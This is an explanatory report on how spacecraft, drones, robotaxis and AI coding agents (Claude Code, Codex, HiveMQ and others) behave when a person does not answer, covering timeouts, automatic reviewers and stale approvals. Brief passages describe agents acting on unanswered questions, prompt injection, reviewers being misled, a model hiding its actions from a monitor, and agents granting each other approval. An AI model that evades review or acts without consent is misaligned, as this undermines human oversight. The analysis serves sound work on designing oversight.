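This time the main fallback was scheduled in advance, so it did not depend on detecting the silence. Engineers had programmed Voyager 2 to reset its orientation several times a year, and NASA expected the next reset, on 15 October, to restore contact after 86 days. But in early August, controllers used a large antenna in Canberra to send a powerful signal in the hope that Voyager 2 would receive it anyway. They waited 37 hours for the result, and on 4 August the spacecraft began returning data.

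Engineers had prepared the scheduled reset before anything went wrong, rather than in the emergency, and the mistaken command did not cancel it. The reset also let the controllers try the signal from Canberra, since they could expect another opportunity if it failed. Voyager 2 could wait because it was coasting through almost empty space, where a few weeks of silence lost some scientific data but put the spacecraft in little danger.

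A spacecraft that is braking to enter orbit cannot wait in this way. If it turns its engine off and asks for help, it may fly past the planet before an answer arrives. For Cassini's arrival at Saturn in 2004, engineers programmed the spacecraft to resume its engine burn of about 90 minutes after a fault, even though waiting for instructions was the safe response during most of the flight.

### A drone that loses its link

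A drone whose radio link fails has less time than Voyager 2 because its battery is running down. Manufacturers usually program it to wait briefly for the signal, then climb to a set height and fly back to where it took off. Other drones hover, land where they are or follow a route to an agreed place.

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of drone, including many that weigh up to 25 kilograms, to have a reliable and predictable way to restore a lost data link or end the flight with less risk to people in the air and on the ground. The rule does not prescribe a single maneuver. An immediate landing may be sensible over an empty field but dangerous over a busy road. A flight home may fail if a crane stands in the way or if the operator launched the drone from a boat that has since moved.

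A drone operator has to choose the fallback for each flight and check it before takeoff, because nobody can correct the height or the landing place once the link is lost. Air traffic controllers also need to know the plan, because they may have to keep other aircraft away from the drone's route. A predictable route can be more useful to them than a slightly shorter one that the drone works out for itself.

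A prepared procedure can still fail when the link is lost. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and flew into restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy said a software fault had kept it from following its programmed lost-link procedure. Operators regained control from another ground station and brought it back. Civil drones depend on the same kind of software. Because a lost-link routine runs only in emergencies, its faults may stay hidden until one occurs, as the fault in Voyager 2's backup receiver did.

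### Preparing a fallback before asking

Software can also stop in a dangerous place. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and asks its user how to handle duplicates. If it stops halfway, some staff may see the old records and others the new ones. TinyFish recommends choosing in advance whether such a system will hold its position, continue with a smaller part of the task, or return to the last state someone confirmed.

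The agent can return to the old records only if it made a copy before it changed them. It should also check that the copy works, and put its question to the user while the old database is still running. Making a copy takes time and storage, but the decision about whether to bother is simple. If the price of preparing the fallback is k, the chance of needing it is p, and it would reduce the harm by B, the agent should prepare it whenever

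k < p × B.

If the user doesn't answer one question in ten and a botched halt would do 100 points more harm than a clean one, the copy is worth up to 10 points. The agent has to make it every time, including the nine times in ten when the user replies.

Even a tested copy becomes a worse fallback over time. If customers place orders in the new database while the agent waits, restoring the old one will erase those orders unless the agent can add them back. The agent therefore needs to know how long the copy will remain usable and act before then. It should also warn the staff who use the records, as well as the user who didn't answer, because staff might otherwise enter orders in a database that the agent is about to replace.

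## What happens when many agents wait for the same few people?

An agent that asks a person for help may be competing with hundreds of other agents for that person's attention. If they all ask at once, each may wait a long time even though everyone who could answer is at work. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had this problem during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

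A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but a car that is unsure may ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that the car then waits for an answer, however long that takes (strategy H), though one usually comes promptly.

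The outage began at 1:09 pm, according to the electricity company's statement in Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo's cars had no notable problems for the first few hours, but at about 3 pm Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, which made the traffic jams worse. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

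Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. These figures don't give a failure rate, because they don't show how many crossings needed a confirmation or how many stops were at dark signals.

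The stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes three cases in its account of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and two others blocked firefighters, including some on their way to the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The same account gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is the number of stops, not cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on records from several city departments, lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency warns that city staff were too busy to record everything, and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

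A second queue, for Waymo's first-responder hotline, made the first one worse. Emergency dispatchers had to phone the hotline when a car blocked a street, and they spent most of their time on hold. Their 31 calls lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes how Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually texted the locations of blocked streets to Waymo's co-chief executive. At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said that the surge of requests from its cars had delayed its answers to both the cars and the hotline.

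Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Koopman thought Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended its service as soon as they began to have trouble. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* instead attributes the problem to the cars losing contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Waymo itself blames the backlog, which fits the slow replies better than a complete loss of contact would, though some cars may have had both problems.

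### How the queue grows

An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can build up. Sixty remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request from a car, so together they can answer 120 a minute. On a normal day they receive 60 a minute, so about half of them are free at any moment and a car almost never has to queue.

A blackout then raises demand to 150 requests a minute. The staff fall behind by 30 a minute, and after 20 minutes 600 cars are waiting. A new request waits five minutes behind them. If demand then returns to normal, the staff catch up by 60 a minute.

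| Minutes since the surge began | Requests per minute | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 150 | 300 | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 | 60 (surge ends) | 600 | 5 minutes |
| 25 | 60 | 300 | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 | 60 | 0 | None |

The queue lasts 1.5 times as long as the surge that caused it, and the cars wait a total of 9,000 minutes. A similar queue may explain why reports of stopped cars in San Francisco were most frequent between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

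Demand only has to exceed capacity by a quarter to cause all this, and it can rise that far suddenly because many cars can run into the same problem at once. Suppose that 3,000 cars each ask for help about once every 50 minutes, for unrelated reasons. The staff then receive about 60 requests a minute, and chance alone will almost never push the rate above 80 or so. But if 450 of the cars drive into a blackout and each starts asking every five minutes, they add 90 requests a minute within the same short period.

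### Why experience from normal days misleads

An agent cannot predict a surge like this from past response times. One such surge a year would add less than a fiftieth of a second to that year's average reply time. A car that relied on the average would expect an answer in half a minute when the real wait was five minutes.

The car would also wrongly conclude that its request had probably been lost, because with a constant response rate and an average reply time of 30 seconds, only about 2% of requests should still be unanswered after two minutes. If 600 waiting cars each resent their request every two minutes, and the staff had to open every message, they would receive 300 more requests a minute, which is more than twice what they can handle.

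An agent's chance of getting an answer in the next minute rises as it moves up the queue. A car with 600 others ahead of it has no chance of an answer in the next minute but a very good chance five minutes from now. Mandelbaum and Shimkin's result for telephone callers implies that, in this case, an agent that loses the same amount with each minute of delay should either act at once or wait until it gets an answer. Giving up after two minutes combines the harm of waiting with the risk of acting alone. An agent therefore needs the length of the queue when it asks, and only the system that manages the queue can provide it.

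The stopping rule is based on the harm from one agent's own wait, so it also leaves out the delay that each request causes for those behind it when staff are fully occupied. This delay is greatest for requests made early in a surge, when the queue still looks short. In the example, a car that asks just as the surge begins gets an answer almost immediately, but its request keeps the queue one car longer for the next half hour, so other cars lose 30 minutes in total. A car that asks at minute 20 waits five minutes itself and delays the others by only five minutes in total.

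Waiting cars can also block one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. He points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may then have to free particular cars before others can move. Answering a car in the middle of the jam quickly doesn't help if the car in front is still waiting for an answer. Stopping is a fairly safe fallback for a single car, but it can become dangerous when hundreds of cars stop in the same streets.

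### Ways to shorten the wait, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to answer the most urgent requests first. If one request in ten is urgent, the cars making those requests get an answer almost at once, but the queue is as long as before, and an ordinary request at minute 20 waits about 5.3 minutes instead of five. Waymo told the city hearing that it had created such a triage system. It is hard to know which requests are urgent. A car may not detect that it is holding up an ambulance several vehicles back, so the ranking has to use information from outside the car. On the night of the blackout, the city sent driverless car companies two messages to avoid the area around a fire in Chinatown, but a Waymo was blocking a street there a few minutes later.

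Staff can also give one answer to many identical requests. If all 90 extra requests a minute ask about dark traffic lights, one decision for the whole area could bring demand back to 60. Similarly, Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights. Since early requests do the most harm to others, an alert triggered by the increase is more useful than one triggered by a long queue.

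A shared answer makes mistakes less frequent but much larger. If staff handled the 1,800 requests about dark lights over 20 minutes separately and were wrong 1% of the time, they would make about 18 mistakes. A single answer that is wrong 1% of the time also causes 18 mistakes per blackout on average, but it causes 1,800 in one blackout out of 100 and none in the rest. A shared answer may also be right for most intersections and wrong for a few. During the San Francisco blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where a car should follow the officer and not treat the light as a four-way stop. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 for a software update, partly because they handled manually controlled intersections badly.

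Agents can also ask less readily as the queue grows. In the example, the cars would have to drop one request in five for the staff to keep up, ideally the requests where an answer would change least. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies the same choice for social media posts that a program can judge alone or send to human moderators. It concludes that fixed thresholds for sending posts to people are inefficient, partly because they ignore changes in the number of posts and in the moderators' capacity.

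William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars could have cleared the jams if they had not needed the confirmations. He may be right, since most of the crossings went well and human checks are fallible. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after relying on a remote worker's wrong information. But the cars asked for confirmation when they were unsure, so their success at other crossings is weak evidence that they would have managed the ones where they asked. A rising threshold also gives agents the most autonomy during emergencies, when conditions are least like those they have learned from.

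Having several reviewers look at each request can make waits longer. On a quiet day, an agent that asks two people and takes the first answer will usually get it sooner. In a surge, if both people work on every request, the 60 staff can handle only 60 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by 90 a minute instead of 30.

Spare staff avoid most of these problems but are expensive. Keeping up with 150 requests a minute would take 75 people, and on a normal day 45 of them would have nothing to do. Calling in the extra 15 only when needed is cheaper, but if they start ten minutes into the surge, 300 cars are already waiting, and the queue stays at 300 until demand falls. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to make sure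 that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

Finally, a company can take agents out of service. The invented queue supports Koopman's argument for doing this early. If the surge lasts five minutes instead of 20, the backlog reaches only 150 and the total time lost falls from 9,000 minutes to about 560, a sixteenth as much, because total waiting grows with the square of the surge's length. In practice the gain would be smaller, because cars already on the road may still need help until they find somewhere to park. Suspending the service also strands people who want a ride, possibly when trains have stopped too.

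### Planning for scarce attention

Some researchers have designed systems assuming that people will be overloaded. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, extended transfer-of-control strategies from the office to large teams of uncrewed aircraft and presented initial results with many aircraft and few people. The system represents each job in the team's plan separately, so it can work out which jobs a person's advice might improve. A small mobile program then carries the decision around the team until a person answers or the program makes the decision itself.

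Unlike with the Waymo cars, a slow answer cannot hold up the team indefinitely, and one program can ask a question about a shared job for all the aircraft involved. But the decision the program makes when nobody replies still has to be acceptable.

More recent work on "learning to defer" trains a system to choose which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. A system that ignores workload may send nearly all difficult cases to the best expert, who cannot keep up. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) limits how many cases each expert receives. Its method estimates how likely each expert is to get each case wrong, then assigns the cases together to minimize the expected cost of mistakes within these limits. In fraud detection tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of mistakes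 by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives.

The gain is modest but requires no extra staff. The method accounts for how much each person can handle but not how long a case has to wait, so it suits a day's suspicious transactions better than a car in the middle of an intersection.

### What California has required since

In April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for driverless cars, some of which take effect later than others. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. Companies must also report immobilised cars, and the department can limit the size of a fleet. The 30-second rule addresses the queue that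 San Francisco's dispatchers were stuck in. The announcement mentions no limit on how long a car may wait for its own remote staff.

San Francisco had asked for more. It wanted the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size and that companies test with city agencies. In May the commission's staff asked Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion into more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection out of scope because road safety is a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. The commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which followed in September, covers exemptions, permits and airports but not disaster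 planning. In November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways over construction zones and emergency vehicles, as the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, and not over its remote staff.

Outsiders still cannot judge whether Waymo has enough people for the next blackout. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per worker. Calculating how long a queue might become also requires knowing how often the cars request help and how long an answer takes. Senator Markey's office asked seven driverless vehicle companies, including Waymo, how often their cars request help, and all seven refused to say.

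## What do current AI agents do when a question goes unanswered?

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs programs, usually in a terminal on a programmer's computer. When it needs a user's preference, it can stop and show a multiple-choice question. In early July 2026, users found that it waited only 60 seconds for an answer and then carried on without one, much as the first Electric Elves did after five minutes.

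### Claude Code's 60-second timer

Anthropic had left the timer out of its release notes, so they don't show when it began. Since version 2.1.200, according to the notes, Claude Code no longer continues past an unanswered question unless the user turns on a time limit. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.200* (2026) dates that version to 3 July. Some people encountered the timer after that date. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes how, on 9 July, Claude Code asked its user which approach to take, picked one while the user was still thinking, and then did the same thing twice more. This user was probably running an older version, since the setting that turns the timer off needs 2.1.200 or later.

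In an online discussion, Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who built the question tool, took responsibility for the change. Users had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and the timer was meant to help them. Anthropic's staff liked it, but Thariq agreed that it should have been optional from the start and mentioned in the release notes.

Some replies supported the idea behind the timer. One user had left Claude Code to work on an hours-long project and came back to find it had asked a question early on and stopped. Another user saw the questions as a last defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. Thariq had not really intended the tool as a safety gate, but recognised that some users had come to treat it as one.

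A timer helps with the stalled project but weakens the defence against attacks. Suppose an agent has eight hours to work overnight and a question comes up after ten minutes. If it waits for an answer, it does nothing until morning. If it guesses and works on a separate copy of the files, a right guess gains almost eight hours of work, while a wrong one wastes computing time and some of the user's attention in the morning. Since the night would have been lost anyway, the guess may be worthwhile even if it is right only half the time. But if the question is whether to delete an old database, a wrong guess could do damage that nobody can repair.

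The timer also applied to the questions that Claude was least able to answer. On 28 May, Anthropic had changed Claude Code to ask multiple-choice questions only for decisions it "genuinely cannot make itself", which removed most of the easier questions. If nobody answered within 60 seconds, Claude made the remaining decisions itself.

Users can now choose a limit of one, five or ten minutes, or leave the setting at "never". The reply times from the Electric Elves give a rough idea of how much difference the choice makes, though they come from people answering questions about meetings, which may take less thought than choosing a program's design.

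| Time limit | Chance of an answer in time if replies take 5 minutes on average | If replies take an hour on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18% | 2% |
| 5 minutes | 63% | 8% |
| 10 minutes | 86% | 15% |
| Never | 100% | 100% |

The choice between one minute and ten makes a large difference for someone at their desk, but if they have gone out, most questions will time out at any of the three limits, so a longer limit mainly delays the guess. The timer only measures how long the dialog has gone without input, so it runs the same way whether the person is thinking hard in front of the screen or has left the building.

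The default action is odd too. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) explains that at the timeout Claude Code uses whichever option the user has selected, or none, and ignores the one marked "Recommended". Someone who selects an option while still weighing the alternatives, and then answers the phone, might come back to find that Claude Code has acted on it. Tsukuboshi's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (2026) advises keeping the setting at "never" for tasks likely to involve important decisions. The setting works only in a user's personal configuration, so a shared project cannot turn on the timer for everyone who works on it.

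An agent may also register an answer when the user has not made a decision. In the discussion that Thariq took part in, several users complained that Claude Code had treated a mouse click as a choice when they had only clicked on the window to bring it into focus.

Anthropic has also made unanswered questions harder to miss. Since 1 July, a background agent can notify its user when it needs input. Later that month, Claude Code began to show how many background agents were waiting, how long each had waited and what its question was. These changes help a user who missed a question, but not one who is asleep, and they don't give Claude any more authority.

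### Codex's timed questions and open questions

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has timed questions, but its AI model can set the time limit. According to *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), each question has an optional field for a time limit in milliseconds. If the model fills it in, the program that displays the question may settle it when the time runs out. Users who had seen Codex answer its own questions after 60 seconds asked OpenAI for a setting to turn this off, and their request was still open on 31 July. One person who replied to Thariq claimed that OpenAI was refusing to add the setting, but the open request alone doesn't establish that.

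Mercer suggests telling Codex in its standing instructions never to fill in the field. This worked for some users, but others still saw countdowns, because the instruction influences what the model writes but doesn't control it. A short script that deletes the field before the question reaches the screen is more reliable. Mercer warns that an unattended job may then stay paused forever, and recommends that users approve harmless defaults before a long run, such as choosing the narrowest option in read-only research.

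Letting the model set the time limit is a questionable design even if the limits are usually sensible, because an overconfident model will leave its user too little time to correct its guesses.

In September 2026, OpenAI began testing another approach, in which Codex asks a question and keeps working. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants Codex to reorganise a program's login code and update its documentation. Codex asks whether the documentation is for internal or public readers, starts on the code, and writes the documentation once the answer arrives. Codex can still stop and wait for an answer when a decision affects the whole next step.

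How much time this saves depends on how much of the work can proceed without the answer. Suppose an agent asks a question at the start of a task that includes three hours of work that doesn't need the answer and one hour that does.

| The user replies after | Total time if the agent stops and waits | Total time if it keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes | 4 hours |
| 2 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
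| 8 hours | 12 hours | 9 hours |

Codex can save at most the three hours that the independent work takes. If the user is still silent after that, it has to wait or guess. It must also judge correctly which parts are independent. If the login code turns out to depend on who will read the documentation, Codex will have made an assumption that nobody approved.

*Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* describes how these questions look to the user in test versions from early September. A small counter shows how many are pending. The user can answer a question, leave it for later, or skip it, which sends Codex no reply. A new question displays a countdown, which disappears when the user opens the question or starts to type. Opening a question is good evidence that someone is there, so a user who opens one and then thinks about it is less likely to run out of time than with Claude Code's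 timer.

A question can also go unanswered because nobody sees it. Some automated sessions have no way of displaying these questions. NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.153.4* lists a fix that tells OpenAI's Astra model to ask them only when the session has the question tool. In both Codex and Claude Code, only the main agent has this tool, so a helper agent, which carries out part of the main agent's task, must report back to the main agent or guess when it is missing a fact.

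### How the products treat permission

Both companies now treat approval requests differently from clarifying questions. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* associates clarifying questions with Plan mode, in which Codex works out an approach before it changes anything. A separate setting, the approval mode, determines when Codex needs permission to run a command. According to other OpenAI documentation, Codex must always get approval before it takes any action that an outside tool labels destructive, a protection that depends on the labels being honest and complete.

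| | Clarifying question | Approval request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Waits, unless the user has turned on a time limit | Waits, or refuses at once if the user prefers |
| Codex | May have a time limit, or stay open while work continues | Waits for the user, or goes to an automatic reviewer if the user has chosen one |
| OpenClaw | Has its own time limit | Has a ten-minute window that the model cannot change |

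The last row covers OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. According to its documentation, nothing the model writes can change the time allowed for an approval, which avoids the weakness in Codex's timed questions.

Claude Code added its immediate-refusal setting on 6 November. The setting denies any action that would have needed a permission prompt, and the agent carries on with the rest of its turn. In the stopping model, this is a timeout of zero with "no" as the default action. It suits an overnight job in which most of the work needs no permission. If the job cannot finish without a particular approval, the user will find it incomplete in the morning, but the agent will have done everything else.

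An agent may also mistake something else for a person's approval. When a background task finishes, Claude gets an automatic message, which since 8 July has stated that no person has provided any input. Anthropic added this statement to keep Claude from acting on approvals fabricated in the session record. Anthropic has also stopped Claude from treating messages from other agents as the user's approval. Otherwise, two agents waiting for the same absent person could give each other permission.

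The remaining weak point is developers' own Claude applications, which can still undo the separation by handling both kinds of request alike. Anthropic closed one such gap on 9 November, and Claude Code now rejects an application's reply to a question if it sets an undocumented field called "afkTimeoutMs". The name suggests a timeout for users who are away from the keyboard.

### Patterns in workflow software

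Companies that sell software for running agents usually let the developer decide what an agent does when no one answers. Most of the options appear in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who run agents on the company's servers, or in HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, written for a platform that connects factory equipment.

| If nobody answers, the agent | Example | Main drawback |
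|---|---|---|
| Keeps waiting | Claude Code's default | The work stops, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Refuses | "Reject" in HiveMQ | A necessary action may not happen |
| Skips the action for now | "Skip" in HiveMQ | The same question may come back in the next cycle |
| Goes ahead | "Continue" in HiveMQ | An unwanted action may happen |
| Asks someone else | Escalation to a manager in Cloudflare | The second person may know less, or be away too |
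| Saves its work and resumes later | Approvals in Cloudflare that can wait for months | Circumstances may change in the meantime |
| Does other work | Codex's open questions | The other work eventually runs out |

Waiting is the simplest pattern, but the user has to know that the agent is waiting. In *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that the agent seemed to freeze. The agent had asked a question and paused, which made the loading symbol disappear, and it would resume once the user answered or pressed "Skip". Time limits have also caused problems in Cursor, according to *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*.

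Cloudflare's examples for expense claims combine several patterns. Put together, they produce this sequence:

1. The agent asks for approval and saves the state of the task.
2. After four hours without a decision, it sends a reminder.
3. After 24 hours, it escalates the request to a manager.
4. After seven days, it stops with an error, and the claim goes unpaid.

This is a transfer-of-control strategy, although the guide doesn't use the term. A week's delay does little harm to most expense claims, so there is time to try two people before the default action is taken. That action is also mild, because the employee can resubmit the claim. In the sample code, however, the reminder and the escalation only write a line in a log. If a developer copied the code without adding a real message, the agent would record an escalation without notifying the manager.

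Saving the state matters because a program that must run for a week may crash or restart before the answer arrives. For agents that write and run their own code, Cloudflare's system records the exact action that needs approval and the results of all earlier steps. When someone approves, it reruns the code, using the recorded results instead of repeating those steps, and then carries out the approved action. Claude works similarly. According to Anthropic's developer guide, a permission request can stay open indefinitely, but if the user may take too long to answer, the application can "defer" the decision, shut down, and later resume from the saved session.

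### Matching the default action to the risk

HiveMQ's platform treats silence differently depending on how much harm an action could cause. Every type of action has a risk tier, and each tier has a suggested starting "lane" for the agent. The times below come from HiveMQ's examples, and developers can change them.

| Risk tier | Suggested lane | What the agent does first | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
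| Low | Autonomous | Acts without asking | No question arises |
| Medium | Supervised | Asks and waits five minutes | Goes ahead |
| High | Controlled | Asks and waits ten minutes | Cancels the action |
| Critical | Controlled, with no exceptions | Asks and waits ten minutes | Cancels the action |

This broadly fits the earlier result about consent, because the scheme treats silence as a yes only for reversible actions. HiveMQ also tells developers to consider how far an action reaches, because changing a setting on one sensor has the same risk tier as changing it across a whole site. Developers should choose the lane according to the widest effect the action could have.

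An agent can also move between lanes according to its confidence. In one example, it acts alone only if it is at least 95% confident, and otherwise moves to a stricter lane. When a language model supplies the confidence figure, an overconfident agent will get less supervision than it needs.

The defaults are less cautious than what the table shows. A new agent on the platform asks for no approvals until a developer configures them. If the developer sets up a request without choosing a timeout action, the built-in rule makes the agent wait five minutes and then go ahead "as if a person approved it". HiveMQ says that an agent in the Controlled lane never acts without an explicit yes. But under its order of settings, a controlled action with no timeout action of its own would follow the built-in rule and run. The guide recommends explicitly setting "reject" for this lane, and a developer would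 be wise to test what happens when nobody answers.

For nights and weekends, HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call or running the agent only when staff are present. It also suggests a short timeout followed by "continue". In one passage, it limits this option to actions that can tolerate running without approval, but in another it gives the same advice for the Controlled lane without that limit. A factory that followed the second version would require approval for its most serious actions during the day and drop the requirement at night, when fewer people could notice a mistake.

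Treating silence as a refusal is not always safe either. HiveMQ's example of a controlled action is an emergency stop on a production line that has failed its quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the agent cancels the stop and the line keeps running. By then, a line making 60 items a minute would have made 600 suspect ones. Stopping is the safe fallback for a car whose driver doesn't respond, and it may be for a production line too, depending on what the line makes and how hard it is to restart. The risk tier reflects how much harm an action could do, but not how much harm might follow if the agent did nothing. A developer has to compare the two before choosing what the agent should do when nobody answers.

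A timeout longer than the interval between an agent's checks can lead to duplicate requests. An agent that checks its sensors every minute and waits five minutes for each answer can have five requests open at once, all about the same fault. HiveMQ advises developers to match the timeout to the interval between checks, and warns that people pay less attention to each request when requests arrive constantly.

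When the law requires a recorded human decision, HiveMQ recommends rejecting the action if nobody answers before the timeout, so that there is always a record. The log should still distinguish a timeout from a person's refusal, or an auditor could conclude that someone had turned down a request that nobody had read.

### An automatic reviewer in place of the absent person

Another way to deal with an absent person is to have a second AI decide whether to approve an action. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can change the project's files but cannot use the internet or alter other parts of the computer. It needs permission for anything beyond that. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a separate AI agent decides these requests. It considers what the user asked for, the company's security rules and the harm the action might do.

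*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI wanted an alternative to asking the user. Frequent approval requests led some users to switch off the sandbox. Others gave permission for any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Users also approved commands they did not fully understand. An automatic reviewer can therefore be an improvement even if it is less reliable than a careful person.

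The post illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI.

| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way to continue | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Codex interrupted its user three times with the reviewer and would have done so 720 times without it. Each refusal includes an explanation, which helps Codex find another approach. Repeated refusals end the run so that Codex cannot keep trying to get around the reviewer.

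The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, and nobody reports having checked whether they were correct. The figures would be the same if seven of the 720 requests were dangerous and the reviewer caught them all, or if 36 were dangerous and it caught only seven, which would make 29 of the approvals mistakes. The snapshot also doesn't show whether anything harmful happened among the 9,280 actions that the reviewer never saw, or whether Codex should have asked its user about more than three actions.

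OpenAI's other tests give some idea of how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses. In made-up cases where an agent went further than its user wanted, for example by weakening security or permanently deleting something, the reviewer refused 90.3%. If it did equally well on real requests, and all seven refusals in the snapshot were right, it would have missed about 75 dangerous actions in a million. But real dangerous requests may be harder to recognise than invented ones. In prompt injection tests, the reviewer stopped 99.3% of attempts to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues think most of those misses were not very serious, and note that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

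They also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests users approve. The figure is weak evidence of good judgment, because the comparison treats users' approvals as correct, and some users may have clicked "approve" without reading the request.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that people and AI systems testing the reviewer misled it, and that it doesn't guarantee security. It also doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or stay inside the sandbox. A user who chooses Auto-review gives the reviewer permission in advance to decide, so the agent is not treating silence as consent. But the user doesn't approve each decision and may never learn about a particular one.

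Claude Code has a similar feature called auto mode, in which a classifier (here, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) checks actions in place of the user. One of the people who replied to Thariq had seen it approve questionable actions and refuse obviously harmless ones. The classifier can also fail to respond. On 3 November Anthropic added a notice for when this happens with a helper agent's action. Previously, the user's main view did not show these failures. Three days later, the company changed what Claude Code does in some setups when its server cannot check an action. Claude Code now refuses the action or asks the user, and it falls back on a built-in classifier only if the user has set it to do so. The user may not be there to answer if they turned on auto mode because they were going out.

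## What should an agent do with an answer that comes late?

Suppose an agent buys parts for a repair workshop. At 8 am it asks the purchasing manager to approve a payment of $9,000 for 300 filters at $30 each, and it needs an answer by 9. When none comes, it asks the manager's deputy, who is also authorized to approve purchases. The manager replies at 3 pm, six hours late.

When the answer arrives, the agent may still be waiting. If the deputy said yes, the agent may have placed the order or even paid for it. Or the supplier may have raised the price to $33 at noon, so the same filters now cost $9,900.

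| Situation at 3 pm | Late yes | Late no | Changed instruction: "Buy only 200" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still waiting, price unchanged | Check the conditions, then order and pay | Close the request and tell the deputy | Replace the order with one for $6,000 |
| Order placed, payment not sent | Carry on, but do not order again | Hold the payment and cancel the order | Ask the supplier to reduce the order before paying |
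| Payment sent | Record the answer and do nothing more | Ask for a refund, and tell the manager what it cannot recover | Try to return 100 filters |
| Nothing ordered, price now $33 | Ask again, showing the new price | Close the request | Ask again, showing the new total of $6,600 |

A late yes is dangerous after the agent has ordered the 300 filters, because an agent that treats it as a new instruction will order 300 more. If the price has risen to $9,900 since the manager agreed to pay $9,000, nobody has approved the new price. The yes is then a *stale approval*, which means permission given for circumstances that have changed before the agent acts.

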